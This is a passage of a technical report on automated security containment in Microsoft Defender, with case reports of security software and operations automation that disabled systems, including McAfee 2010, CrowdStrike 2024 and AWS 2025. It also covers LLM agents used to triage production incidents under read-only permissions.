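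The special treatment depends on Defender recognising what a server does. trackr.live advises companies to check which machines carry the "critical asset" label before relying on that treatment. An unlabelled payroll server might not receive it, even though the server could be just as important to a company on payday.

### Isolating workstations

Until 2026, attack disruption could contain a device by having neighbouring devices block it, but could not order the device to isolate itself. Microsoft's *What's new* lists automatic isolation as a preview feature in May 2026. Microsoft says in its announcement that the feature supports workstations managed by Defender for Endpoint. Restricting it to workstations keeps full isolation away from servers, where a mistake does most harm. The isolation is time-limited, but the announcement does not give the limit.

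The announcement describes one attack in detail, at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows program to download and run more malware. The timing was as follows:

| Time | Event | Seconds since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 9:23:20 | Two detectors raise alerts in the same second | 0 |
| 9:25:02 | The software decides to isolate the computer | 102 |
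| 9:25:16 | The isolation playbook starts | 116 |
| 9:25:28 | Isolation is complete | 128 |

Linking the alerts and choosing an action took four-fifths of the delay. Acting on the first alert would have been faster but based on less evidence. The total delay of 128 seconds is far below the average breakout time CrowdStrike reports, 29 minutes, but well above the fastest, 27 seconds.

The 128 seconds exclude the time before detection. Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 8:30 and 9:22, which would give the attacker a head start of one to 53 minutes, but a table in the same announcement puts the opening at about 9:23:20. The downloaded malware was already running when the alerts appeared, and the timeline lists preparations to keep it on the computer. QNET's staff would still have had to check and clean the machine.

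Microsoft saw no sign that the attacker had tried to reach other computers, so the case can't show how much damage isolation prevented. Vendors also have an incentive to publicise successes. This case shows that the product can act within about two minutes, but not how often it does so or how often it isolates the wrong machine.

Staff can usually release an isolated computer by clicking a button, but the computer has to receive the command. Microsoft warns that devices using web proxies, which relay their internet traffic, may not recover from isolation unless staff use a selective form that keeps some connections open. An isolated laptop that sends all its traffic through a company VPN may lose contact with Defender's service. These warnings predate automatic isolation, but the automatic feature triggers the same action that analysts trigger by hand.

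If an isolated computer stops responding, administrators can download a script that forces its release. Each script runs only on certain versions of Windows, works only on the device it was made for, and expires after three days. Someone also has to get it onto a machine with no network connection. This is a reasonable fallback for a few laptops, but if one faulty detection isolated 10,000 computers and 1,000 of them stopped responding, staff would have to download and deliver 1,000 separate scripts.

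A mistaken isolation can also take time to notice. Windows shows the user a message that the computer has been isolated, but Macs and Linux machines don't, so their users may report a broken network and the help desk may start by checking the cables.

### What a 99% confidence level leaves open

In an earlier version of its overview, Microsoft claimed only that attack disruption had a "high signal-to-noise ratio". The 2026 version puts confidence for containment actions at "99% or higher based on real production data". Microsoft defines this confidence as the precision of its detectors, the share of their positive verdicts that are correct.

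A precision of 99% is far above the thresholds for both the laptop and the login server, so if it holds for each action at each company, it mostly settles whether to act. But it is hard to know what the figure measures.

A detector's precision can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by verdict, by incident or by device, and the difference is greatest when false positives are correlated. For example, a detector might give 100 verdicts, of which 99 are correct and lead to the isolation of one computer each, while one is wrong and leads to the isolation of 500. Its precision is 99% by verdict but only 17% by device, because 99 of the 599 isolated computers were compromised.

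An average over all customers can also hide large differences among them. Suppose that 100 companies each suffer one wrongful containment a year, and that Defender correctly contains 9,900 assets, all at ten companies that attackers target heavily. Overall precision is 99%, but at the other 90 companies every containment is a mistake. Because of Axelsson's base-rate problem, a company that is rarely attacked should expect lower precision than the average, even with the same software.

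The 99% figure also depends on what counts as an error. Defender lets staff classify an alert as a true positive, a false positive or "Informational, expected activity". A company that hires people to test its defences might use the third label for the resulting alerts, since the detector correctly recognised an attack technique but nobody was attacking. An employee who loses access during the test is disrupted as much as by a false positive. Microsoft's overview does not specify how the figure counts such cases, or real attacks in which Defender contains a harmless device alongside the compromised one.

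Errors are even harder to define when the software acts on a prediction. Since March 2026, a generally available feature has contained users whose credentials seem to be exposed and at risk of misuse, sometimes before anyone has misused them. It blocks new sessions without ending existing ones, a milder action that suits the weaker evidence. But if nobody ever misuses the account, the containment may have prevented an attack or may have been unnecessary.

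Microsoft checks its detectors' verdicts using a combination of machine learning, signals from across its products and classification by its own experts. The detectors rely on some of the same kinds of evidence, so if a detector and the model that checks it both classify a harmless program as malicious, the mistake may be recorded as a correct verdict. Expert review reduces this risk, especially if the experts look at evidence that the detector did not use.

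Microsoft also tests new detectors in audit mode, where they record what they would have done without doing it, and then releases them gradually. This exposes many mistakes before they hurt anyone. Statistics from audit mode can miss errors, however, because no employee is cut off and so nobody calls the help desk to report a wrong verdict. A new detector also needs a long record before its precision is clear. Even if it made no mistakes, it would need about 300 detections to show with 95% confidence that its precision was at least 99%.

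As of May 2026, according to trackr.live, Microsoft had not published an aggregate false-positive rate for attack disruption. Its documentation explains how to reverse an action but gives no typical reversal times. Customers can collect some of the data themselves from the history in Microsoft's Action Center and from a searchable table of the product's automatic actions and blocks, introduced in preview in July 2025. Counting releases is not enough to measure false positives; someone has to judge each case, because operators release a computer after cleaning a real infection as well as after a mistake.

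A single company may see only a handful of containments a year, too few to estimate a small error rate. An outside body could pool records from many companies. To be useful, that body would have to report how many actions of each kind the product took, how many were wrong, how long people waited for release, and how many devices the largest single mistake affected.

### Exclusions

According to Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption*, customers can exempt user accounts, groups of devices, and network addresses in advance. Exempting a group of devices from all automatic response also turns off automatic investigation for that group. To leave attack disruption entirely, a customer must open a support case and explain the decision. The product then still sends alerts but takes no action.

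Microsoft recommends against exclusions because they leave gaps for attackers, but trackr.live suggests exempting machines such as a tablet in an operating theatre or a workstation on a trading floor. It argues that the business should draw up the list of exemptions because the security team can't judge alone which interruptions are intolerable.

Who is right depends partly on the 99% figure. If an alert is 99% likely to be right, the threshold formula justifies exempting a machine only when the extra harm from a mistake, *F*, exceeds 99*D* − 100*R*. A mistaken isolation would have to be almost 99 times as harmful as the attack it is meant to stop. Very few machines meet that condition, although a tablet that surgeons are using might. If only half of a company's alerts are right, exemption makes sense as soon as *F* exceeds *D* − 2*R*, and the list of exempt machines could be much longer.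 A company therefore needs to measure the precision of its own alerts to know how long its list should be.

A company can also exempt specific programs and network destinations, such as a management tool, so that they stay reachable from an isolated computer. trackr.live notes that automatic isolation follows the same rules as manual isolation. Old exceptions added for convenience may therefore leave a path open when the software isolates a computer.

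### What Defender can undo

Microsoft says a customer's security team can undo all of attack disruption's automatic actions. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes the procedure. The incident carries an "Attack Disruption" tag, and a diagram of the attack labels each suspended user and contained device. An operator can select a user or device in the diagram and release it there, or use the Action Center instead.

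Releasing a contained user restores their access but not their lost work. Containment can end every program running in the user's remote sessions, such as a calculation that had been running for six hours.

For Defender's automated investigations of individual files and programs, Microsoft says only that staff can undo "most kinds" of action. The ones that the software takes automatically include:

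- quarantining a file
- removing an entry from the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings
- stopping a process or a service
- disabling a driver
- removing a scheduled task

Staff can restore a wrongly quarantined file on many devices at once. However, a file that Defender quarantined from a shared network folder may be unrecoverable, because the computer may no longer have permission to reach the folder. Also, one of the restore commands brings back every file that the company's custom blocks quarantined on that device within the last 30 days. Someone who runs it to recover a harmless accounting program could also release malware.

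Actions taken through Live Response have no undo. Live Response gives a security analyst a remote command line on a computer for running scripts and collecting files. The buttons in Defender perform a fixed set of actions, so Microsoft can write a reversal for each one. An analyst's script could do almost anything, so no general command can reverse it. An LLM agent with access to a similar command line would have the same problem, but could make many more changes before anyone checked them.

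### Pausing, restoring and scripted isolation

Some products reduce the harm of ransomware without disconnecting the computer from the network. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* mentions that Google Drive automatically pauses synchronisation when it detects files that ransomware has encrypted. Synchronisation normally copies each change on a laptop to the cloud, so without the pause the encrypted versions could replace the good ones. A mistaken pause does little harm, because the employee can keep working and only the cloud copies fall behind. However, the ransomware can still encrypt the files on the laptop and attack other machines.

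According to iTnews, Microsoft's OneDrive concentrates on detecting ransomware and recovering files afterwards. Recovery can wait until someone has confirmed the attack, so a false alarm need not interrupt anyone's work. But restoring earlier versions can discard later legitimate edits, and it doesn't help if the attacker has already stolen the files. Both cloud features suit companies that worry more about losing documents than about an intruder moving through the network.

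Red Canary, a security company, offers automation that operates Defender from outside. Customers combine actions into playbooks, and Red Canary's *Response Actions for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* lists isolating a computer and ending its isolation as separate actions. This gives customers more control than attack disruption does, but they could also write a playbook that isolates a computer and has no step to release it.

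Red Canary's "selective" isolation keeps open the connections that the customer has listed in Defender, but if the list is empty, the software isolates the computer fully. A hospital that chooses the selective option to keep its records program connected, but forgets to list the program, will still have it cut off on any computer that is isolated.

### Agents that investigate and leave the repair to an engineer

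Defender can take a few actions without human approval. Amazon's Kiro team instead uses an LLM agent that investigates widely and leaves the decision to a person. Kiro is a family of AI tools for writing software, and the team runs the service that passes users' requests to language models. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the agent triages alarms from that service, which means finding out whether an alarm is real, what has broken and whom it affects.

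Each alarm opens a ticket, and a program starts one agent session for each ticket. The agent opens the matching playbook from an index of 107. It then searches logs and measurements, posts its findings on the ticket, and links each claim to the query that produced it. For difficult judgements, it asks models from three providers and looks for more evidence if their answers differ. All three may still give the same wrong answer if they are given the same misleading log entry.

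In one incident, an alarm sounded at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's answers were stalling halfway through. After 13 minutes and 35 seconds the ticket had a diagnosis, before a human investigation would have begun, according to the team. The diagnosis left two possibilities, a software bug or a problem with adding capacity. An engineer read the evidence and chose whether to report the problem to another team or fix the bug.

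Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read information. This figure describes the agent's usual behavior and doesn't limit what it can do. At that rate, about nine calls in a 300-call investigation would change something, and one deletion could matter more than all the other calls. The agent's accounts on Amazon's cloud provide a stronger safeguard because they have read-only permissions. It can't use them to restart or delete anything there, even if it reaches the wrong conclusion. It can still write to tickets and use them to contact other teams. When ten agents investigate the same incident, a shared record ensures that they file one report with the responsible team instead of ten.

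The agent can also change what later agents read. The system stores each correction from an engineer and supplies it to every future session. Agents also draft new playbooks for people to review. Both save work when an alarm recurs, but one wrong lesson could mislead many investigations. Somarouthu acknowledges that the process has failed before, when the software that records lessons accepted whatever text was pending.

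Leaving the decision to an engineer has the same weakness as an approval gate, because a clear but wrong explanation may persuade them in the middle of the night. The links to the original queries help because an engineer can check the most important claim without repeating the whole investigation. How often engineers follow those links would measure the safeguard better than the share of calls that are read-only.

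Anthropic's experience suggests checking an AI's claims about root causes first. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the company, describes AI as superhuman at observing logs and traces (records of a request's path through a system). But he finds that it still struggles to distinguish causation from correlation when looking for the root cause of an incident.

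Causes and effects are easy to confuse during an outage, because many measurements change at once. Suppose a faulty update slows a shop's checkout and impatient customers keep reloading the page, so traffic and errors rise together. An agent might blame the traffic and recommend more servers, which would cost money and leave the faulty update in place. Checking which change came first would help, as would looking at a part of the system that still runs the old version.

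The Kiro team describes an investigation that went beyond a correlation. An alarm on a new model looked like a general capacity shortage, but the agent matched each error to the part of the system that had handled the request. It found that 96.5% of the errors came from two parts and that the remaining parts had none. (The other 3.5% are unexplained.) This made a general shortage unlikely and suggested that the parts had unequal quotas. The agent then used its read-only access to check that explanation and found a hidden bug in another system that the service relied on.

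Somarouthu writes that an engineer could have done all of this, but not on a weekend night in the middle of an incident. The engineer still has to judge the result. Palcuie's talk also covers how to bring AI into on-call work without eroding people's expertise, a practical concern for any team whose engineers mostly read finished diagnoses. An engineer who has not traced a fault through the logs in a year may be slower to notice that the agent has reported a symptom as the cause.

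## Case reports: security software that disabled what it protected

Vendors publish little about the ordinary mistakes of their security products. But when a product disables working computers at many companies in one morning, customers complain in public and the vendor has to explain what happened. These explanations and press reports show how a wrong action spreads on real networks and what it takes to undo it.

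### McAfee, April 2010: a quarantined system file

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released version 5958 of its list of known malware. On computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, the new list wrongly identified svchost.exe, a file Windows uses to run many of its own services, as the virus W32/Wecorl.a.

McAfee's software then tried to clean or quarantine the file. Microsoft warned that this would make the machine restart repeatedly, and Krebs on Security (2010) reported that other machines lost their network connection. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, described the result as a denial of service.

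Many companies updated their computers through ePolicyOrchestrator, McAfee's central management tool. According to DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, this tool seems to have spread the faulty list faster, but could not deliver the correction because the affected machines had lost their network connection.

McAfee withdrew the list and issued a corrected one, which protected computers that still had the file. For the others, it offered a repair tool that suppressed the false detection and restored svchost.exe. ABC11's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) reproduces McAfee's warning not to restart a computer before using the tool. Restarting is the first thing many people try when a computer misbehaves, so some users probably made the damage worse before they heard the warning. A computer without a network connection couldn't download the tool, so someone had to bring it to the machine.

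McAfee's statement that day referred only to "a number of customers", without a count of machines. A thread on its support forum about the problem had more than 27,000 views within hours, but views are a poor measure of how many computers failed. The tool could restore the system file, so the permanent loss was mostly working time and unsaved data.

### Microsoft Defender, January 2023: deleted shortcuts

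Microsoft Defender has a rule called "Block Win32 API calls from Office macro", which stops macros, the small programs inside Office documents, from using certain Windows functions. On 13 January 2023, after a faulty update, the rule began to match harmless files, and Defender deleted them. Most were shortcuts, the small files behind the icons in the Start menu and on the taskbar. The programs were still installed, but employees had lost the usual way to open them. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) gives Microsoft's account of the incident.

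The deletions happened only where a customer had set the rule to "block". An administrator who chose that setting to stop macros had little reason to expect that it could delete files. Four builds of the update contained the error. Microsoft's account gives no total of affected machines. It does include a query for checking whether a customer has the rule enabled on more than 10,000 devices, so Microsoft evidently expected trouble at large organisations.

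Microsoft corrected the rule in the next build, but Woodgate notes that it did not restore the deleted shortcuts, so Microsoft published a script to do that. gHacks' *Microsoft Script to restore (some) deleted Windows shortcuts after Defender ASR incident* found that an early version covered only 33 applications and restored icons in the Start menu but not on the taskbar. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some administrators had so much trouble with the script that they wrote their own.

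Later versions of the script also restored taskbar icons and searched the snapshots that Windows sometimes keeps of older files. Microsoft had released version 5.0 by 23 January, ten days after the deletions. Administrators had to run the script with a command that bypasses Windows' restrictions on scripts, and users had to sign out and in again to see the result.

Even then, Microsoft promised to recreate Start menu links only for a "significant sub-set" of the affected applications. An employee's own shortcut to a project folder could probably be recovered only if a snapshot contained it. If Defender had quarantined the shortcuts instead of deleting them, a script could have restored them all.

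### Microsoft Entra, April 2025: accounts wrongly marked as stolen

Entra ID is Microsoft's service for signing in to company accounts. In April 2025 it locked out employees at many organisations because it had wrongly flagged their credentials as leaked.

Microsoft's support staff explained the lockouts in a statement reproduced in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025). The company had been recording some users' refresh tokens, which keep people signed in without asking for their password again, when it should have recorded only information about the tokens. On Friday 18 April, Microsoft noticed this and cancelled the tokens as a precaution. The cancellation accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, and those alerts led to a second containment action, the lockouts.

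Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) instead emphasises a new Microsoft program for revoking leaked credentials, which appeared in customers' systems just before the lockouts. Cyber Security News' *Microsoft Addresses Entra ID Token Logging Issue, Alerts to Protect Users* (2025) attributes the alerts to both causes. Microsoft's statement does not mention the program, but logs published by Office 365 for IT Pros show that it arrived at 05:00:42 UTC and acted on the author's account at 05:01, so it was clearly involved in some way.

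Microsoft said that the tokens belonged to "a small percentage of users" but did not say how many accounts were locked. Some alerts were for people who sign in without a password, which was one sign that the alerts were false. Administrators could restore access by marking a user as safe or resetting the password. The Office 365 for IT Pros article reports that its writer was able to reset his own password through a self-service page even though his account was blocked.

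Administrators had to avoid clearing accounts that someone really had stolen. Petri recommends checking when Entra last updated each user's risk and clearing only the accounts that belong to this incident. Microsoft's statement put the false alerts between 4 and 9 a.m. UTC on Sunday 20 April, but the author's logs show his account blocked on Saturday 19 April. An administrator who trusted the official dates would have left accounts like his locked. Microsoft's service health dashboard also showed no problem, which made the shared cause harder to recognise. Once administrators had cleared the accounts, little damage remained beyond the lost time, which the Easter weekend probably limited.

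### Railway, May 2026: a suspended cloud account

Railway runs other companies' programs and databases and has about three million users. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud automatically suspended Railway's account, along with many others. Khanduri and De Arkland, who work for Railway, describe the consequences in *Incident Report* (2026).

The suspension stopped every Railway machine on Google Cloud. Programs that Railway hosted on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware kept running, but the system that supplied their locations to Railway's network was on Google Cloud. The network had stored copies of those locations. When the copies began to expire about fifteen minutes later, customers' traffic could no longer reach the programs, and at the worst point nothing hosted by Railway was reachable.

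Google restored Railway's access to the account at 22:29 UTC. Khanduri and De Arkland put the suspension at 22:20, but their timeline lists alarms at 22:10 and engineers identifying the suspension at 22:19, so at least one of these times must be wrong. Either way, Google lifted the suspension within about twenty minutes. The outage lasted until 06:14 the next morning, with 98% of it after Google restored access.

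Restoring the account did not restart everything the suspension had stopped. Disks were back by 23:54 and the network at about 01:30. Railway then restarted services in stages so that the backlog of queued work would not overload them. GitHub, where developers store their code, began limiting Railway's requests because so many arrived at once, which blocked some logins again. Lifting the suspension took minutes, but the reversal time *T*, in the sense used earlier, was about eight hours.

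The suspension also caused a permanent loss, *L*. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) quotes a customer who made an emergency move to another provider, and reports that users couldn't reach their database backups during the outage because the dashboard was down. Railway decided to keep Google Cloud only as a backup, which may cost Google much of a contract worth at least $10 million a year.

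The reason for the suspension is disputed. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Google had seen a surge of abuse, especially cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had warned the users affected. Railway says that Google did not contact individual customers beforehand. Railway runs programs for millions of strangers, so some of them may have been mining, in which case the alert was right about a few users but the suspension affected all of them.

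### Computers cut off and certificates removed, 2026

Four smaller cases from 2026 involve security products acting on companies' own computers and networks.

On 2 February, SentinelOne, which sells endpoint detection software, began flagging a harmless file as malicious. SentinelOne's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026) traces the error to another company's list of file reputations. IsDown's *Elevated False Positive Alert Activity* (2026), a copy of an earlier notice, adds that the software disconnected some computers from the network where customers had turned on automatic enforcement. SentinelOne corrected its own list and set every installation to ignore the file, and each computer received the correction when it next contacted SentinelOne. The incident lasted about four hours. SentinelOne warned that its management console might slow down while the correction spread.

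In a similar case in March, Palo Alto Networks' security service blocked a domain because several outside threat lists had wrongly classified it as malicious, according to the company's *ADNS/ADNSR* (2026). The company restored access by disabling the faulty detection.

At the end of April, Microsoft Defender removed two DigiCert root certificates, which Windows uses to decide whether to trust websites and programs. Attackers had recently obtained DigiCert certificates and used some of them to make malware look legitimate. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, explains that Microsoft added a detection rule to protect customers quickly, but the rule also matched the legitimate root certificates.

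This time the correction also restored what the software had removed. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, told DigiCert's customers that updating Defender should restore the certificates automatically. But according to Underhill, some organisations had mistaken the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt whole systems. Microsoft's update could not recover the effort spent rebuilding, or anything they hadn't saved from the old systems.

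In late June, Microsoft Defender flagged part of Datto RMM, which IT departments use to manage computers remotely. IsDown's *Cagservice.exe being flagged as malicious (Rapidstop) by Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports that the affected computers went offline in Datto, so administrators lost the tool they would normally have used to repair them. Microsoft corrected the detection in a later update, but the incident remained open for 16 days.

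Mechdyne's undated *Rapid Response to Security Incident* describes a similar failure. Security software blocked another remote management tool, from N-able, and cut the affected computers off from the internet and all company resources. Staff at Mechdyne, which supports other companies' IT, could still reach the machines because one port stayed open for remote management. They had to work out whether the alert was false or whether attackers had tampered with the N-able software.

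Security software can also do harm when it correctly identifies a threat. From 14 April 2026, Windows updates blocked old versions of a driver with a serious security weakness. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that several backup products used the driver. Their customers could no longer open some backups normally, and attempts to restore files from them could time out. The block therefore interfered with a tool that a company would need after a ransomware attack.

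### CrowdStrike, July 2024: a withdrawn file and crashed computers

CrowdStrike's outage was the largest of these failures. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 the company released a content update, a file that tells its software on Windows computers what to look for. The update was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques. The file made Windows crash, though the software had not judged any computer to be infected.

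CrowdStrike withdrew the file in just over an hour. By then, more than 8 million Windows computers had entered restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. A computer that crashes each time it starts may not stay on long enough to receive a corrected file, so staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, one at a time.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online by the evening of 24 July, almost six days after the release, and about 99% by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete by 29 July.

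These percentages overstate the first week's recovery because they count all of CrowdStrike's Windows installations, including those that never crashed. If a third of the installations had crashed, for example, 97% online would mean that about one crashed computer in eleven was still down after almost six days.

CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists the repairs to the software, including reviews by two outside security companies and a check that stops the software from reading beyond the data it has received. The software had not acted on an alert, so better evidence about attacks would not have prevented this outage. The outage still belongs with the containment cases because the fault arrived through the same channel that delivers detection rules.

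### Correlation, reach and staging

| Case | Shared cause | Could the undo reach what it had to repair? | Staged rollout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2010 | One entry in a malware list | Often not, because machines were offline or restarting | Unclear |
| Defender shortcuts, 2023 | One detection rule | Yes, but many shortcuts had no saved copy | Unclear; four builds carried the error |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | One content file | Not on machines that kept crashing | No |
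| Entra, 2025 | One cancellation of tokens | Yes, through an administrator or a password reset | Unclear |
| SentinelOne, 2026 | One reputation list | Apparently yes | Unclear |
| Railway, 2026 | One automated action against many accounts | Yes for the account, but its services needed separate repairs | Apparently not |

The errors in all six cases were correlated. The shared cause was often outside the affected organisation, and sometimes outside the vendor too. A SentinelOne customer could have tested all its own playbooks and still lost computers because of another company's list.

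A quick reversal required being able to reach the machines, but that alone was not enough. In both Defender cases, Microsoft could send a correction to working computers. The 2026 correction restored the certificates, but in 2023 administrators needed a separate script, which couldn't recover everything. These cases give buyers a reason to ask what a product saves before it acts, as well as whether it can still receive commands afterwards.

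In the McAfee and CrowdStrike cases, the repair was simple but many machines could not receive it. Entra avoided this problem because the faulty state was on Microsoft's servers, where an administrator could change it from any working computer.

Security Boulevard reported in July 2024 that CrowdStrike admitted it did not release every update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file to only 1% of its customers' computers during the hour or so before it noticed the fault, and they had crashed at the same rate as in the actual release, about 80,000 computers would have gone down instead of 8 million.

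Staging would have helped less in the Defender shortcut case unless Microsoft had found the error sooner. A crashed computer stops reporting within minutes, but one that has lost its shortcuts still looks healthy to monitoring software, so the problem goes unnoticed until users complain. Vendors also have a reason to skip stages during an attack. Microsoft wrote the DigiCert rule to protect customers from certificates that attackers were already using, and staged testing would have made most of them wait longer for that protection.

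### Which mistakes become public

These cases are a biased sample because correlated errors are more likely to make the news. A product that wrongly isolates one laptop at each of 1,000 companies causes 1,000 help desk calls but probably no news coverage, whereas the same 1,000 mistakes at one hospital would be reported. This bias helps explain why all the errors in the table are correlated, so the table is weak evidence of what proportion of wrongful containments have a common cause.

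Successful containments also go mostly unseen unless a vendor advertises them. So do the faults that staged rollouts catch early. If a vendor stops a bad rule after it has reached 200 computers, those customers may never learn that it nearly reached everyone else, and the episode won't appear in a comparison like this one. A list of failures can therefore show how things go wrong, but not how often they do or how well staging works.

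A few small cases become public. Missouri S&T (2026), a university, reported in August that its security system had wrongly flagged installations and updates of Autodesk design software as suspicious and automatically isolated some computers. The IT department made a fix and saw no further isolations. The university's status page doesn't give the number of computers isolated or the time taken to reconnect them, the two figures most useful for estimating the harm.

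A mistake affecting a single account can also draw public attention. In November 2026 a developer wrote that Google had banned his account while he was trying to use Antigravity, one of its AI products. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Elon Musk and the head of Epic Games joined the discussion. Google then called the suspension a mistake by its systems for detecting hijacked accounts. ETV Bharat's *Account Disabling Was Mistake, Not Linked To Gemini And Antigravity* (2026) adds that the developer had regained his account, and that he thought a gift activated on a long-inactive account had looked like fraud.

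Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to let more people restore such accounts by text message "in seconds, without waiting on us". That could speed up reversal for many users whose cases drew no attention. It also suggests that these users previously had to wait for a review, though their cases left no public record of how long they waited.

The companies responsible also choose what to publish. While customers described endless restarts, McAfee first acknowledged "moderate to significant performance issues", in a statement reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*. The most detailed report on the Railway outage comes from Railway itself. Railway can describe the damage hour by hour, but only Google knows which signals led to the suspension of Railway's account and how many of the other accounts were also wrongly suspended.

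## Case reports: operations automation and AI agents that caused outages

The software that keeps online services running can also take them down, usually with no LLM involved. Operators sometimes publish detailed accounts of these failures, as Facebook did for its October 2021 outage and Amazon did for its October 2025 outage. In both outages, automatic health checks that work well when one part fails took working equipment out of service.

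### Facebook, October 2021: name servers that withdrew themselves

Facebook's backbone is a private network that connects its data centres to one another and to smaller sites nearer to users. Facebook (2021) reported that on 4 October a maintenance command, intended only to assess available capacity, cut every connection in the backbone. A tool that audits such commands should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

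Losing the backbone was enough to take down Facebook's services. An automatic safeguard then made them harder to restore:

1. The smaller sites run name servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into a numerical address. This translation system is called DNS.
2. Each site announces to the rest of the internet how to reach its name servers.
3. A name server that can't contact the data centres withdraws its announcement, because the lost contact suggests a faulty network connection.
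4. With the backbone gone, every site failed this test and withdrew. The name servers still worked, but nobody could reach them.

The rule makes sense when one site has a fault, because users can turn to the others. But when every site loses contact at once, no healthy site is left to take over. This is another case of correlated false positives, in which one shared fault made every name server wrongly classify itself as unhealthy.

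The withdrawal probably made little difference to users at first, since the services behind the name servers were already unreachable. It did more to hinder the repair, because many of the tools that Facebook's engineers use to investigate outages depend on DNS and stopped working. The engineers also lost their out-of-band access, which is meant to work when the main network doesn't. Facebook had to send staff to the data centres, where security measures against intruders slowed them down. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, put the outage at almost six hours.

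Even then, the engineers couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Facebook credits the smooth restart to its "storm" drills, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never rehearsed losing the backbone.

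Railway had a similar gap before Google Cloud suspended its account in 2026. According to Khanduri and De Arkland, the company had tested the system that directs its network traffic, including on live traffic, and the system could survive losing several machines but not every machine on Google Cloud at once.

### Amazon, October 2025: an address record that automation emptied

Amazon's outage also involved DNS. Many services in the company's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rely on a database called DynamoDB. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB, and software updates them as machines fail or are added. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025) explains how that software removed every address from DynamoDB's record for the region.

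A program called the Planner writes plans that specify which machines should receive traffic. Another program, the Enactor, applies the plans to the DNS records. AWS runs three independent copies of the Enactor in separate locations, so that updates continue if one fails. On the night of 19 October, two of them collided:

1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use. It was, so the Enactor began updating records one by one, but unusual delays held it up.
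2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans. The second Enactor applied one of them quickly and then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied.
3. At the same time, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was out of date by then and didn't prevent this.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use. This removed all the addresses from the record.
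5. Without an active plan, the system was in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. People had to repair it.

This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on which step happens first. AWS ran more than one Enactor in case one failed, which made the collision possible. STRATUS, the repair system discussed earlier, rules out this kind of collision by allowing only one agent at a time to make changes. AWS could also have prevented it by repeating the age check at each write, or by blocking the deletion of any plan in use.

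The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. Engineers identified the cause in 50 minutes and restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. Correcting the original fault therefore took about 18% of the total time.

Automated recovery attempts caused much of the remaining delay. AWS's management software must hold a "lease" on each physical server before it can start new virtual machines on it, and it needs DynamoDB to keep the leases current. Many leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the software tried to re-establish so many at once that attempts timed out before they finished, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management machines, and the leases had been re-established by 5:28 a.m.

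### Health checks that removed working capacity

New machines could now start, but a backlog delayed their network settings. The delay disrupted the health checks for AWS's Network Load Balancer, which distributes traffic among a customer's machines. The health-check system put new machines into service before their settings had fully arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment being checked was healthy. The software repeatedly removed equipment when a check failed and put it back when a later check succeeded.

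These reversals overloaded the health-check system. Its checks slowed down, which triggered an automatic failover that took more capacity out of service. Some customers no longer had enough machines to handle their traffic.

Suppose an application has 12 machines, each running at 60% of capacity. If health checks wrongly remove four, the other eight run at 90% and users may notice nothing. If they remove a fifth, the remaining seven would need to run at 103%, so requests start to fail. All five removals rest on the same kind of evidence, and a system that judges each machine separately can't take into account that the fifth will cause an outage.

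AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Almost three hours later, at 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off the automatic failover, which returned the healthy machines to service and stopped the connection errors.

Other automation removed machines as a routine repair when it couldn't easily replace them. After health checks failed, automation terminated machines behind Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, while new ones were still hard to start. Redshift, a data analysis service, automatically replaces machines whose credentials have expired. The replacements couldn't start, so some customers' databases stayed locked. AWS freed the last of them at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

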